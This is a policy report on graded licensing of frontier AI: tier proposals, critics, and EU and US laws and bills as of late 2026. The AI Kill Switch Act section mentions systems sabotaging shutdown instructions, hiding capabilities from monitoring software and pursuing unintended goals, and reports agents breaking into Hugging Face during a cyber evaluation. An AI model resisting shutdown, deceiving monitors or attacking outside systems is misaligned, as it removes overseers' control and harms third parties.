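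So the evidence is good enough to separate AI systems whose risks are very different. A program that sorts photographs can't help anyone grow a virus, and no plausible error in the estimates would put it in the same tier as a frontier model. But frontier models can't yet be reliably separated from one another by expected deaths. For those models, a regulator would do better to follow Koessler and colleagues and base the tier on capabilities, using rough risk estimates to help set the thresholds.

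Larger trials would help, but requiring one for every model would be impractical. By the usual rule of thumb, halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many participants, or some 600 people working for eight weeks, and the developer might have replaced the model before the results came out. The regulator could instead use an occasional trial to check the cheaper tests. If a model scored well on a written virology test but didn't improve novices' laboratory work, the regulator could raise the score at which the stricter tier begins, or choose a better test.

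## What would a graded licence for AI require, and what do its critics say?

Once a regulator has decided how to sort AI systems into tiers, it still has to decide when a developer must apply for a licence, what the developer must prove, and when it can revoke the licence. Published proposals differ widely on each point.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues outlined licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for training them. In April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a licence for releasing the most advanced future models. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces their text in *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, describes three licences in its briefing *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder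 of the Future of Life Institute, set out five risk tiers in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes licensing users.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What needs permission | What the applicant must provide | What the tier changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Capabilities that could severely threaten public safety | Wide release, and possibly training | Tests of dangerous capabilities and controllability, with checks by outside experts | Whether and how the developer may release the model |
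| Senators' framework | Over 10²⁶ training operations, if the model is general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Release, with notice before training | Safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | How widely the developer may share the model |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ training operations; a data centre above 10¹⁷ operations a second; an application built on a licensed model | Training, running the data centre, building the application | Risk plans and shutdown procedures; customer checks; a declared purpose | Nothing, because the "tiers" are three kinds of activity |
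| Aguirre | Strength in autonomy, generality and intelligence, plus a compute cap | Training and release in the higher tiers | A safety case and independent audits | Requirements from none at all to a ban |
| *The AI Driver's Licence* | Any system in the EU AI Act's high-risk category | Use | An online course, a test and valid ID | Nothing, because one licence covers all such systems |

In December 2024 the senators' plan became a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired with that Congress a few weeks later. ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), uses the same three licences as the briefing.

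In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a single broad category of frontier AI. Critics pointed out that the category seemed to include Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and possibly every modified copy of it. A search for "Llama-2" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face returned 3,276 models. After this criticism, the group dropped the amount of training data as a criterion and planned lower tiers in which developers would only have to report what they were doing. Its model bill of 2024 sorted systems into low, medium, high and extremely high concern.

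### What sets the tier

None of these proposals uses a figure for expected harm to set a tier. Anderljung and colleagues come closest to grading by danger. They suggest four levels, which they illustrate mostly with biology:

- **No severe risk.** A chatbot can answer elementary-school questions about biology. Frontier regulation adds no restrictions.
- **No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty.** An assistant can read and summarise a large scientific literature but has no new insights. The developer keeps the weights away from high-risk parties and watches for new techniques that make the model more dangerous. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model can move down a level.
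- **Severe risks, but some safe uses.** An assistant can help create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them. The developer checks who its customers are, restricts further training of the model and may limit it to beneficial uses.
- **Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably control.** An assistant can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture. The developer doesn't release it, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

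The 12-month rule is the weakest part, because a year without incidents provides almost no evidence about a one-in-a-million risk of a pandemic. A regulator would do better to let the model move down only after it had passed new tests.

The senators' framework would also base the terms of a licence on the model's risk. A low-risk model could be licensed for release with open weights, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or have limited public use. But the framework does not define the boundary between "low" and "higher" risk, so the agency would have to set it.

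Aguirre grades a system by how many of three properties it is strong in. A system that is weak in all three faces no requirements. If it is strong in one, officials may ask for a safety case, depending on its risks and uses. A system strong in two needs registration before training, and audits and an approved safety case before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the developer's plan before training begins, and the finished system must have features such as an off switch that nobody can remove. A system that exceeds 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ operations a second when running, is banned until governments agree to lift the cap.

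The count is easy to understand and is a reasonable guide to the danger of losing control of a system, but it is a worse guide to misuse. A program that designs viruses brilliantly and does nothing else might be strong only in intelligence. It would then fall in the same tier as a chess engine, unless officials used their power to require more of it.

The other proposals would also miss many specialised biology models. Anderljung and colleagues leave most narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI and suggest separate rules for them. The senators include models meant for bioengineering, but only above 10²⁶ operations, and specialised biology models have generally needed far fewer. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues, in response to Altman's 2023 proposal, that licensing is especially insufficient if it covers only efforts above a certain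 scale of capabilities.

ControlAI's limit for data centres has the opposite problem. A data centre running at the limit of 10¹⁷ operations a second would need more than three years to reach the group's threshold for a training licence.

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years

About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual choice for AI training in 2024, can in theory reach that speed. Many universities and ordinary companies would therefore need a licence for computers that are too slow to train a frontier model in any useful time.

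### Before training or before release

A regulator can base a licence for release on tests of the finished model, but before training there is no model to test, so it mostly has to judge the developer. Under the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues describe, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. They compare this to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights.

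ControlAI asks for more at this stage. Applicants would have to explain in detail how they would manage the model's risks during development and deployment, including how they would shut it down. The senators ask only for notice before training, and for safeguards and cybersecurity during it. Their approach is less burdensome, but it gives officials no clear power to stop a training run they consider reckless.

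The proposals are vaguer about how a licence ends. Anderljung and colleagues would let a developer keep its licence only while it met the safety standards, and note that financial regulators can already revoke a bank's authorisation. ControlAI would let an expert board order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications. The senators' framework has no rule on withdrawing a licence, a serious omission because a model can become more dangerous after its release.

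### One model under two schemes

The hypothetical developer in the previous section had a model that helped novices in the laboratory as much as the AI models of mid-2025 did. The best estimate was that the model would add about four expected deaths a year, but the plausible range ran from slightly fewer deaths to about 16 more.

Suppose the developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model. Under ControlAI's scheme, the developer needs a licence before training starts, the data centre almost certainly needs another, and any company that builds a product on the model needs a third. Under the senators' framework, the model is below the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to notify anyone and may publish the weights as soon as training ends. The expected deaths don't affect either result.

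Now suppose training takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so both schemes apply. The senators' agency would evaluate the model before release, considering only its safeguards against the four listed threats and not its likely benefits. Officials could allow open weights if they believed the low end of the estimate, or restrict the model to vetted customers if they believed the high end.

ControlAI's regulator might ban the same model regardless of the laboratory evidence, because the group wants to prohibit AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier developers are trying hard to automate large parts of their own research, so a strict reading of this ban could cover most leading models. The two schemes therefore differ on when the developer needs permission, and even on whether the model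 should exist.

The four levels described by Anderljung and colleagues probably fit this evidence best. The trial was inconclusive, so the model would go into the second level. The developer could offer it as a service but would have to be careful about who received the weights.

### Licensing users

*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes that an international standards body such as ISO decide what users need to know. Independent organisations would teach and test them, and governments would check that AI companies turned away anyone without a licence. A licence would take roughly 5 to 12 hours to get and would be permanent unless new models created a need for more training.

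A course like this could reduce accidents, but it would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a member of the ransomware gang could pass the test as easily as a hospital's security engineer. Swiss gun licensing, which the proposal itself mentions, is a better precedent. Buyers don't need safety training but do have to pass a background check, and most permits last five years.

The choice of systems is also odd, because the EU's high-risk category mostly covers sensitive uses, such as choosing employees or marking exams. A manager using AI to sort job applications would need a licence, but someone asking a general-purpose chatbot about viruses might not. A user licence makes more sense for a few dangerous capabilities than for every system in a broad legal category.

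### Could a regulator do the assessments?

Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, on research by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing may be technically or institutionally infeasible. Licensing would need a dedicated agency, criteria for who must apply, and standards for testing models before release. These could take months or years to establish, while the models keep changing.

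In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Carpenter (2024), a longtime scholar of the FDA, examines how far drug approval could work for AI. He defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. A company will run more tests if it knows that the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. Drug companies also earn most of their profits from new products, so they have good reason to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval they will soon need again.

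Some of the conditions that make licensing work for drugs are missing for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, point out that a molecule is easy to identify. When someone modifies an AI model, it is unclear whether the result is a new product, and whether test results from the old version still apply.

Drug regulators also know roughly what could go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely it is. But AI testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of the US financial system before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

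Finally, clinical trials are hard to run in secret because they involve hospitals, funding agencies and outside scientists. An AI company can test a model privately and may not document the results. American banks are much more open to inspection than AI companies, partly because government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. Frontier training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators can probably detect them, the small number of companies makes supervision easier, and better tests may be developed. Carpenter adds that governments can try parts of an approval system without committing to a full FDA-style agency, and that such experiments may be easier to reverse in AI than elsewhere.

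Guha and colleagues recognise that many of their objections to licensing also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. An agency that can't judge a licence application will learn little from an audit report. But its incompetence does more damage under licensing, because applicants can't proceed until it decides.

This is a good reason to build the agency before giving it a veto. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad duties, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, while officials closely monitor compliance and learn enough to write detailed rules. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at designing them. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports serious consideration of approval regulation but lists several steps that governments should seriously pursue before applying it to frontier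 models. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, likewise want governments to avoid overregulating now while gaining the ability to regulate competently later.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) goes further and recommends testing partnerships instead of approvals. It notes that most major developers already take part in testing voluntarily, and calls for more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute that ControlAI hoped to turn into a regulator. Partnerships are cheaper and would teach officials a lot. But they work only as long as companies cooperate, and officials could not stop a company from releasing a model after a bad test result.

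### Large companies and market power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to licensing in June 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that limiting advanced AI to licensed companies would benefit only incumbents and that governments couldn't enforce the limit.

The claims that a licence can't be enforced and that it would keep competitors out are hard to combine, because a licence nobody can enforce won't keep many competitors out. Both could be partly true if law-abiding start-ups gave up while criminals ignored the rule. The licence would then have the drawbacks of restriction but provide little of the safety.

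How much a licence harms competition depends on where the threshold is. If an application cost $5 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A licence confined to the frontier would therefore exclude few small companies that could otherwise compete.

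A fixed compute threshold eventually covers models that are no longer at the frontier, though, because computing gets cheaper and each year more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations. When this objection came up in California in 2024, legislators amended SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, so that it would cover only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. Anderljung and colleagues would also have the government subsidise smaller developers' compliance costs.

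Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, worries more about political power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that if advanced AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, the few people allowed to use the full models will have enormous power over everyone else. Anyone who wanted that power would try to take over the licensed companies or the agency. Howard would regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

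Howard's argument is strongest against licences that restrict open weights. Far more organisations can run a frontier model than can afford to train one, so a rule against publishing weights concentrates power. But his remedy would also give frontier models' capabilities to everyone who wants to hurt people, and punishing harmful uses afterwards is a poor defence against a pandemic.

Carpenter's analysis also implies that a regulator might come to prefer a market with a few large companies, because it is easier to supervise. The regulator might also become too close to those companies, which economists call regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues suggest several precautions, such as making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry and using independent experts. ControlAI proposes a commission on which neither political party holds more than a bare majority. But it also suggests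 funding the agency with fees from the companies it regulates, as the FDA does. Fees can pay for faster reviews, but they make the agency depend on the companies' continued success.

### Open weights and modified copies

Critics can fairly say that a licence for open weights isn't really a licence, because nobody can revoke it after the weights are published. The regulator can only be strict before publication. Anderljung and colleagues would put a model in the lowest level only if it were extremely unlikely to pose severe risks even after substantial later improvements. For open weights, testers should therefore try to remove the model's safeguards and train it in dangerous skills, since someone will probably do so after publication. They also have to guess which techniques people will invent over the next few years, and no test can fully cover those.

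Refusing publication stops outside researchers from studying the weights and small companies from adapting the model cheaply. It may prevent very little harm if similar weights are already available. Requiring a licence to publish may also raise the problem of prior restraint.

Most modified copies of a model change its style or teach it about a narrow subject, so requiring a full assessment for each of the 3,276 Llama 2 models would have been absurd. ControlAI would automatically approve applications that were "substantially similar" to existing ones and had no significant capability upgrades. This could let small differences build up, as they did with the hip implant described earlier. An AI regulator could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, instead of the last one approved.

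### Staying under the threshold

Developers can change how they build a system so that it needs no licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, which did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Training it almost certainly took fewer than the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 1047 would have applied. Its performance depended partly on the computation it used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

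What counts as training is also unclear. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to generate practice problems with one model, then 7 × 10²⁵ to train another model on them. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁶, above the senators' threshold, but each part is below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning after release. A company could also run hundreds of small models together on one task. The regulator could write a rule for each case, but companies would look for gaps, and officials would have to spend their time auditing computer use instead of studying dangers.

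A threshold based on capabilities avoids these accounting tricks. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring more regulation. This is a strong objection if untested models go into the lowest tier. If they go into the strictest tier, as unfamiliar medical devices do, a company has to test its model to move it to a lower one. The company could still deliberately run poor tests, so the regulator would need its own testers or independent ones.

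### Licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules to companies that spend a lot on advanced AI, for example more than $1 billion a year on research and development, and would mostly stop trying to draw lines between models. They compare AI companies to banks. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's products because it needs constant protection against new attacks.

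Regulating the company also covers dangers that licensing a model wouldn't. A careless developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or the company might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether a modified model was a new one. A company could report regularly on the dangerous capabilities it had found, and separately before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

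A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious.

They admit their proposal may cover too little. If dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop, a company that spends $50 million could release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the rules wouldn't apply to it. They have no good answer. They worry that strict controls on everyone who has a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and they would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure.

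Entity-based regulation could include licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave its requirements open, with options ranging from disclosure to the kind of operating licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. But a company's budget is a poor measure of how likely its products are to hurt people, or how badly. It seems more useful for deciding which companies officials should watch constantly. Whether those companies may release a particular model should still depend on what the model can do, and a smaller company shouldn't be exempt if there is good evidence that its model is dangerous.

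### Developers abroad

A developer that dislikes one country's rules could train its models in another. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate how people use AI within its borders, but he thinks the usual tools work much less well for regulating the development of more capable systems around the world.

Moving abroad would be a less effective way to avoid a licence for release than a licence for training. A drug company can't avoid the FDA by moving its factory to another country, because it still needs approval to sell in the United States. Aguirre would similarly require approval from the national authorities wherever people can use a model. A developer that left a country would still need a licence to keep its customers there, and losing a large market would be expensive.

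But this protects people only from products that companies sell openly. A criminal in a licensing country can download weights published elsewhere, and a pathogen made with the help of an unlicensed model can cross any border. Strict training rules could even make matters worse if they drove developers to countries with weaker protection against theft. If one country acts alone, its licence will therefore probably work better against fraud and unsafe consumer products than against the worst catastrophes, unless most leading developers are subject to its laws. The licence might still give the country time to prepare if developers elsewhere are a year or two behind.

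### Approving a dangerous system or refusing a safe one

A regulator can approve a system that turns out to be dangerous, or refuse one that would have been safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe model is worth $2 billion to society and a dangerous one does $98 billion of damage. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, approving it has a positive expected value when

(1 − p) × $2 billion > p × $98 billion

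This is true only when *p* is below 2%. The regulator should refuse a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, even though 19 out of 20 such models would not be dangerous.

Better tests help a regulator license fewer dangerous models and reject fewer safe ones. Once the regulator has the best tests available, making the pass mark stricter involves a trade-off. If 100 developers each applied to license a model, and 95 of the models were safe and five were dangerous, a stricter pass mark would block more of the five but also reject more of the 95.

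| Pass mark | Safe models refused | Dangerous models approved | Total loss if each dangerous model does $98 billion of damage | Total loss if each does $18 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | $206 billion | $46 billion |
| Strict | 30 | 1 | $158 billion | $78 billion |

The strict pass mark is better when the damage is $98 billion, and the lenient one is better when it is $18 billion. This is a clear practical argument for grading, because a single standard for all AI systems would be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

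Officials may not fairly weigh the risk of approving a dangerous model against the risk of refusing a useful one. Deaths caused by an approved model make the news, but patients will never know if a refused model would have helped doctors find a cure that could have saved them. That gives officials a reason to be too cautious, although pressure from a rich industry may push them the other way. They can make mistaken refusals easier to correct by publishing their standards and reasons. The Cato Institute complains that in the informal American vetting of 2026, nobody knows what makes a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

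**Staged release.** The regulator can also reduce the damage from a mistaken approval by first allowing the model only for a limited group of customers. Suppose this stage has an 80% chance of revealing any danger, when only a tenth of the damage has happened. Suppose also that the delay reduces the value of a safe model from $2 billion to $1.8 billion.

expected damage from a dangerous model: 80% × $9.8 billion + 20% × $98 billion ≈ $27.4 billion

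highest acceptable probability of danger: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 27.4) ≈ 6%

The regulator can now approve a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, which it would have to refuse if full release were the only option. But if the limited release had only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, as it might for a rare catastrophe, the highest acceptable probability would fall back to about 2%.

A regulator could grant a provisional licence, approving a model on condition that the developer finishes certain studies afterwards. Drug regulators do this, with disappointing results. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry, and the agency may be reluctant to take it away from patients.

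An expiry date gives the developer a reason to finish the studies. If a licence ends after a year unless the developer submits them, delay costs the developer money, and officials don't have to begin a contested process to withdraw the model. Renewal also lets officials consider new jailbreaks, better tools and more skilled attackers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment about every three months, which could help the regulator decide whether a full review should come sooner.

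Short licences also have a drawback, because a hospital won't want to build its records system on a model that might become illegal next year. The regulator could give existing customers time to switch when the problem is minor, and reserve immediate shutdown for serious dangers. Refusals could expire too, so that a developer could apply again after six months with new safeguards or better evidence. Open weights can't be recalled when a licence expires, so a licence to publish them has to meet the standard for a permanent approval.

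## How close do current laws, bills and company rules come to graded licensing?

At the start of December 2026, a company could train and release a frontier model in the European Union or the United States without a licence. But European law sorts AI systems into categories with different duties, three American states have laws on catastrophic AI risk, and several bills in Congress would let officials delay or stop a model.

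Two of those bills would allow officials to stop a model that is already on sale. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give that power to the commerce secretary. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and introduced it in July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, from the Democrat Ted Lieu, would give the power to the secretary of homeland security. A third bill, the American AI Security Act of November 10, would send models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

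| Law or bill | Severity floor | Probability | Imminence | Who decides, and on what evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | No figure | Part of the definition of risk, with no figure | Not required | European Commission, after evaluating the model | Withdrawal of the model; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (law) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" risk | Only shortens the deadline for reporting incidents | The developer, under its own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
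| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same as California | Same as California; outside verifiers also weigh probability against benefits | Required for an emergency order | Commerce secretary, on a written finding | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 10 deaths or $100 million, or a loss of control that hurts nobody | None for a shutdown order | The incident must already have happened | Homeland security secretary, after consulting other officials | Up to $20 million a day |
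| American AI Security Act (bill) | Serious cyber threats, or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Capabilities that "could" lead to these harms | Not required for a review | NSA, from access to the model and the developer's test results | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

Each numerical floor is a single threshold, with no higher tiers for more severe harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that might kill 60 people is in the same legal category as one that might kill 60 million, and stricter duties depend on the size of the company.

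### The European Union

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is the definition a graded licence would need. But the Act mostly sorts systems by what people use them for, and officials don't calculate probability or severity to decide which rules apply. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and lists high-risk uses, such as choosing employees. A carefully built hiring program and a carelessly built one both start in the high-risk category, although a provider can take some systems out of it by documenting that they pose no significant risk.

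A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment before anyone can sell it. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, so it doesn't need an official's permission. The exceptions include AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and for these the Act works much like a licence. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

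The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can add other models to this group. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It can release the model without waiting for the Commission's answer.

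The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to graded licensing. Developers that sign it agree to define tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to leave a safety margin. They also agree to release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This covers most of what Caputo and colleagues recommended, except that the companies draw the boundaries and decide where each model falls.

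The Commission's main power comes after release and, unlike a licensing authority's, depends on finding a problem first. If its own evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse.

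### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to harm above the threshold in the table. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, and must follow it. The developer must publish a report on each new model before or at release. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

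The duty to comply turns a company's own promises into something like licence conditions. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the state can fine it for releasing one. But the developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could remove or weaken a condition instead of breaking it. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that spends billions on a model.

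New York came closer to limiting which models developers can deploy. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition and made the law similar to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

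Illinois's law is the only one of the three that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has only told officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, which readers can't detect from the published document alone. But none of the three laws makes a developer wait for permission.

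### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would take over much of this state legislation and add a power to stop models. It has three tiers of developer, described in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- **Frontier developer:** has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
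- **Large:** has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- **Very large:** has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organisation.

The bill licenses only those verification organisations. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be insufficiently safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A licensed verifier can't be sued over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing its licence has to deter careless work.

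The verifiers would apply a standard very close to the Hand formula. They would find a model's safeguards adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. No other American bill described here requires anyone to weigh probability so directly. Because benefits also count, though, a very dangerous model could pass if it is useful enough.

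The definition of catastrophic risk also accounts for marginal risk by excluding information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend a dangerous answer by showing that Wikipedia has the same information, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer. This partly settles which baseline to use, a question Koessler and colleagues left open. A separate clause on weapons leaves room for dispute, because it covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's open-weight model makes the assistance public.

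A bad assessment wouldn't necessarily stop a release. The verifier recommends corrections, the developer must say what it has done or plans to do about them, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The verifier must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, wants Congress to add tools for making companies fix known gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, makes a similar complaint. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report needn't involve any harm, so the government would learn about many small failures but could act only on large ones.

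To stop a model, the secretary first issues a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Either order can cover part of a model's use, such as access by particular groups of people, and can depend on whether the developer has certain safeguards. An order could therefore do much of what a licence with conditions does, except that the secretary has to justify it at a hearing and it expires unless the secretary acts again.

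The bill applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised program for designing viruses would be exempt however dangerous it was. Officials could also raise the compute threshold but never lower it. If developers learned to reach today's most dangerous capabilities with a tenth of the computation, officials couldn't extend the rules to those models without a new law.

### What the sponsors disagree about

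The bill would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which would override the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Senate rejected an earlier attempt at preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act came the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

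On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, the bill's formal sponsor, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

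Trahan's version would be stricter than the original, but it appears no closer to licensing, because none of the reported changes concerns the word "imminent" or requires permission before release.

The original had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will expire in early January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can veto what they pass. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could become law.

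### Waiting for an incident, or for a judge

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system once a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The company must obey at once. It can ask the secretary to reconsider, but no reply within five days counts as a refusal. It can then go to a federal appeals court.

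Covered incidents would include some that injure no one, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding a capability from the software monitoring it. They would also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. That definition is broad enough to cover fairly ordinary malfunctions, though the secretary's response has to be proportionate.

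The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, as the testing organisation METR described in its August investigation. OpenAI could argue that this was structured testing, and the government could reply that a test isn't controlled once the system attacks a real company. The exclusion weakens a bill about AI systems that escape control, because developers are most likely to discover such behaviour during tests. Congress could fix this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test.

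The bill also comes close to a graded system in one provision, which covers rules on shutdown capabilities. Officials writing those rules must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, switch off one of its capabilities or suspend it altogether, depending on the "severity and immediacy" of a credible risk. Under such rules, companies would need to be capable of a graded response before anything went wrong, but the secretary could order that response only after an incident.

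Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. Its trigger is more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same scale of harm as in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. Involving a judge helps protect a company from an administration that wants to punish it out of dislike. But a judge may know little about AI, and the company will have far more evidence about its own model than the department does. People can fairly be suspicious of a developer drafting the law that would regulate it, but that doesn't make the trigger too high or too low.

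### Washington's interventions of June 2026

On June 2, without waiting for any of these bills, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, agencies must set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk notes.

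Yet in the same month, export controls led Anthropic to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration's concern was national security. Officials had dismissed such worries for months, and Bullock traces their change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks.

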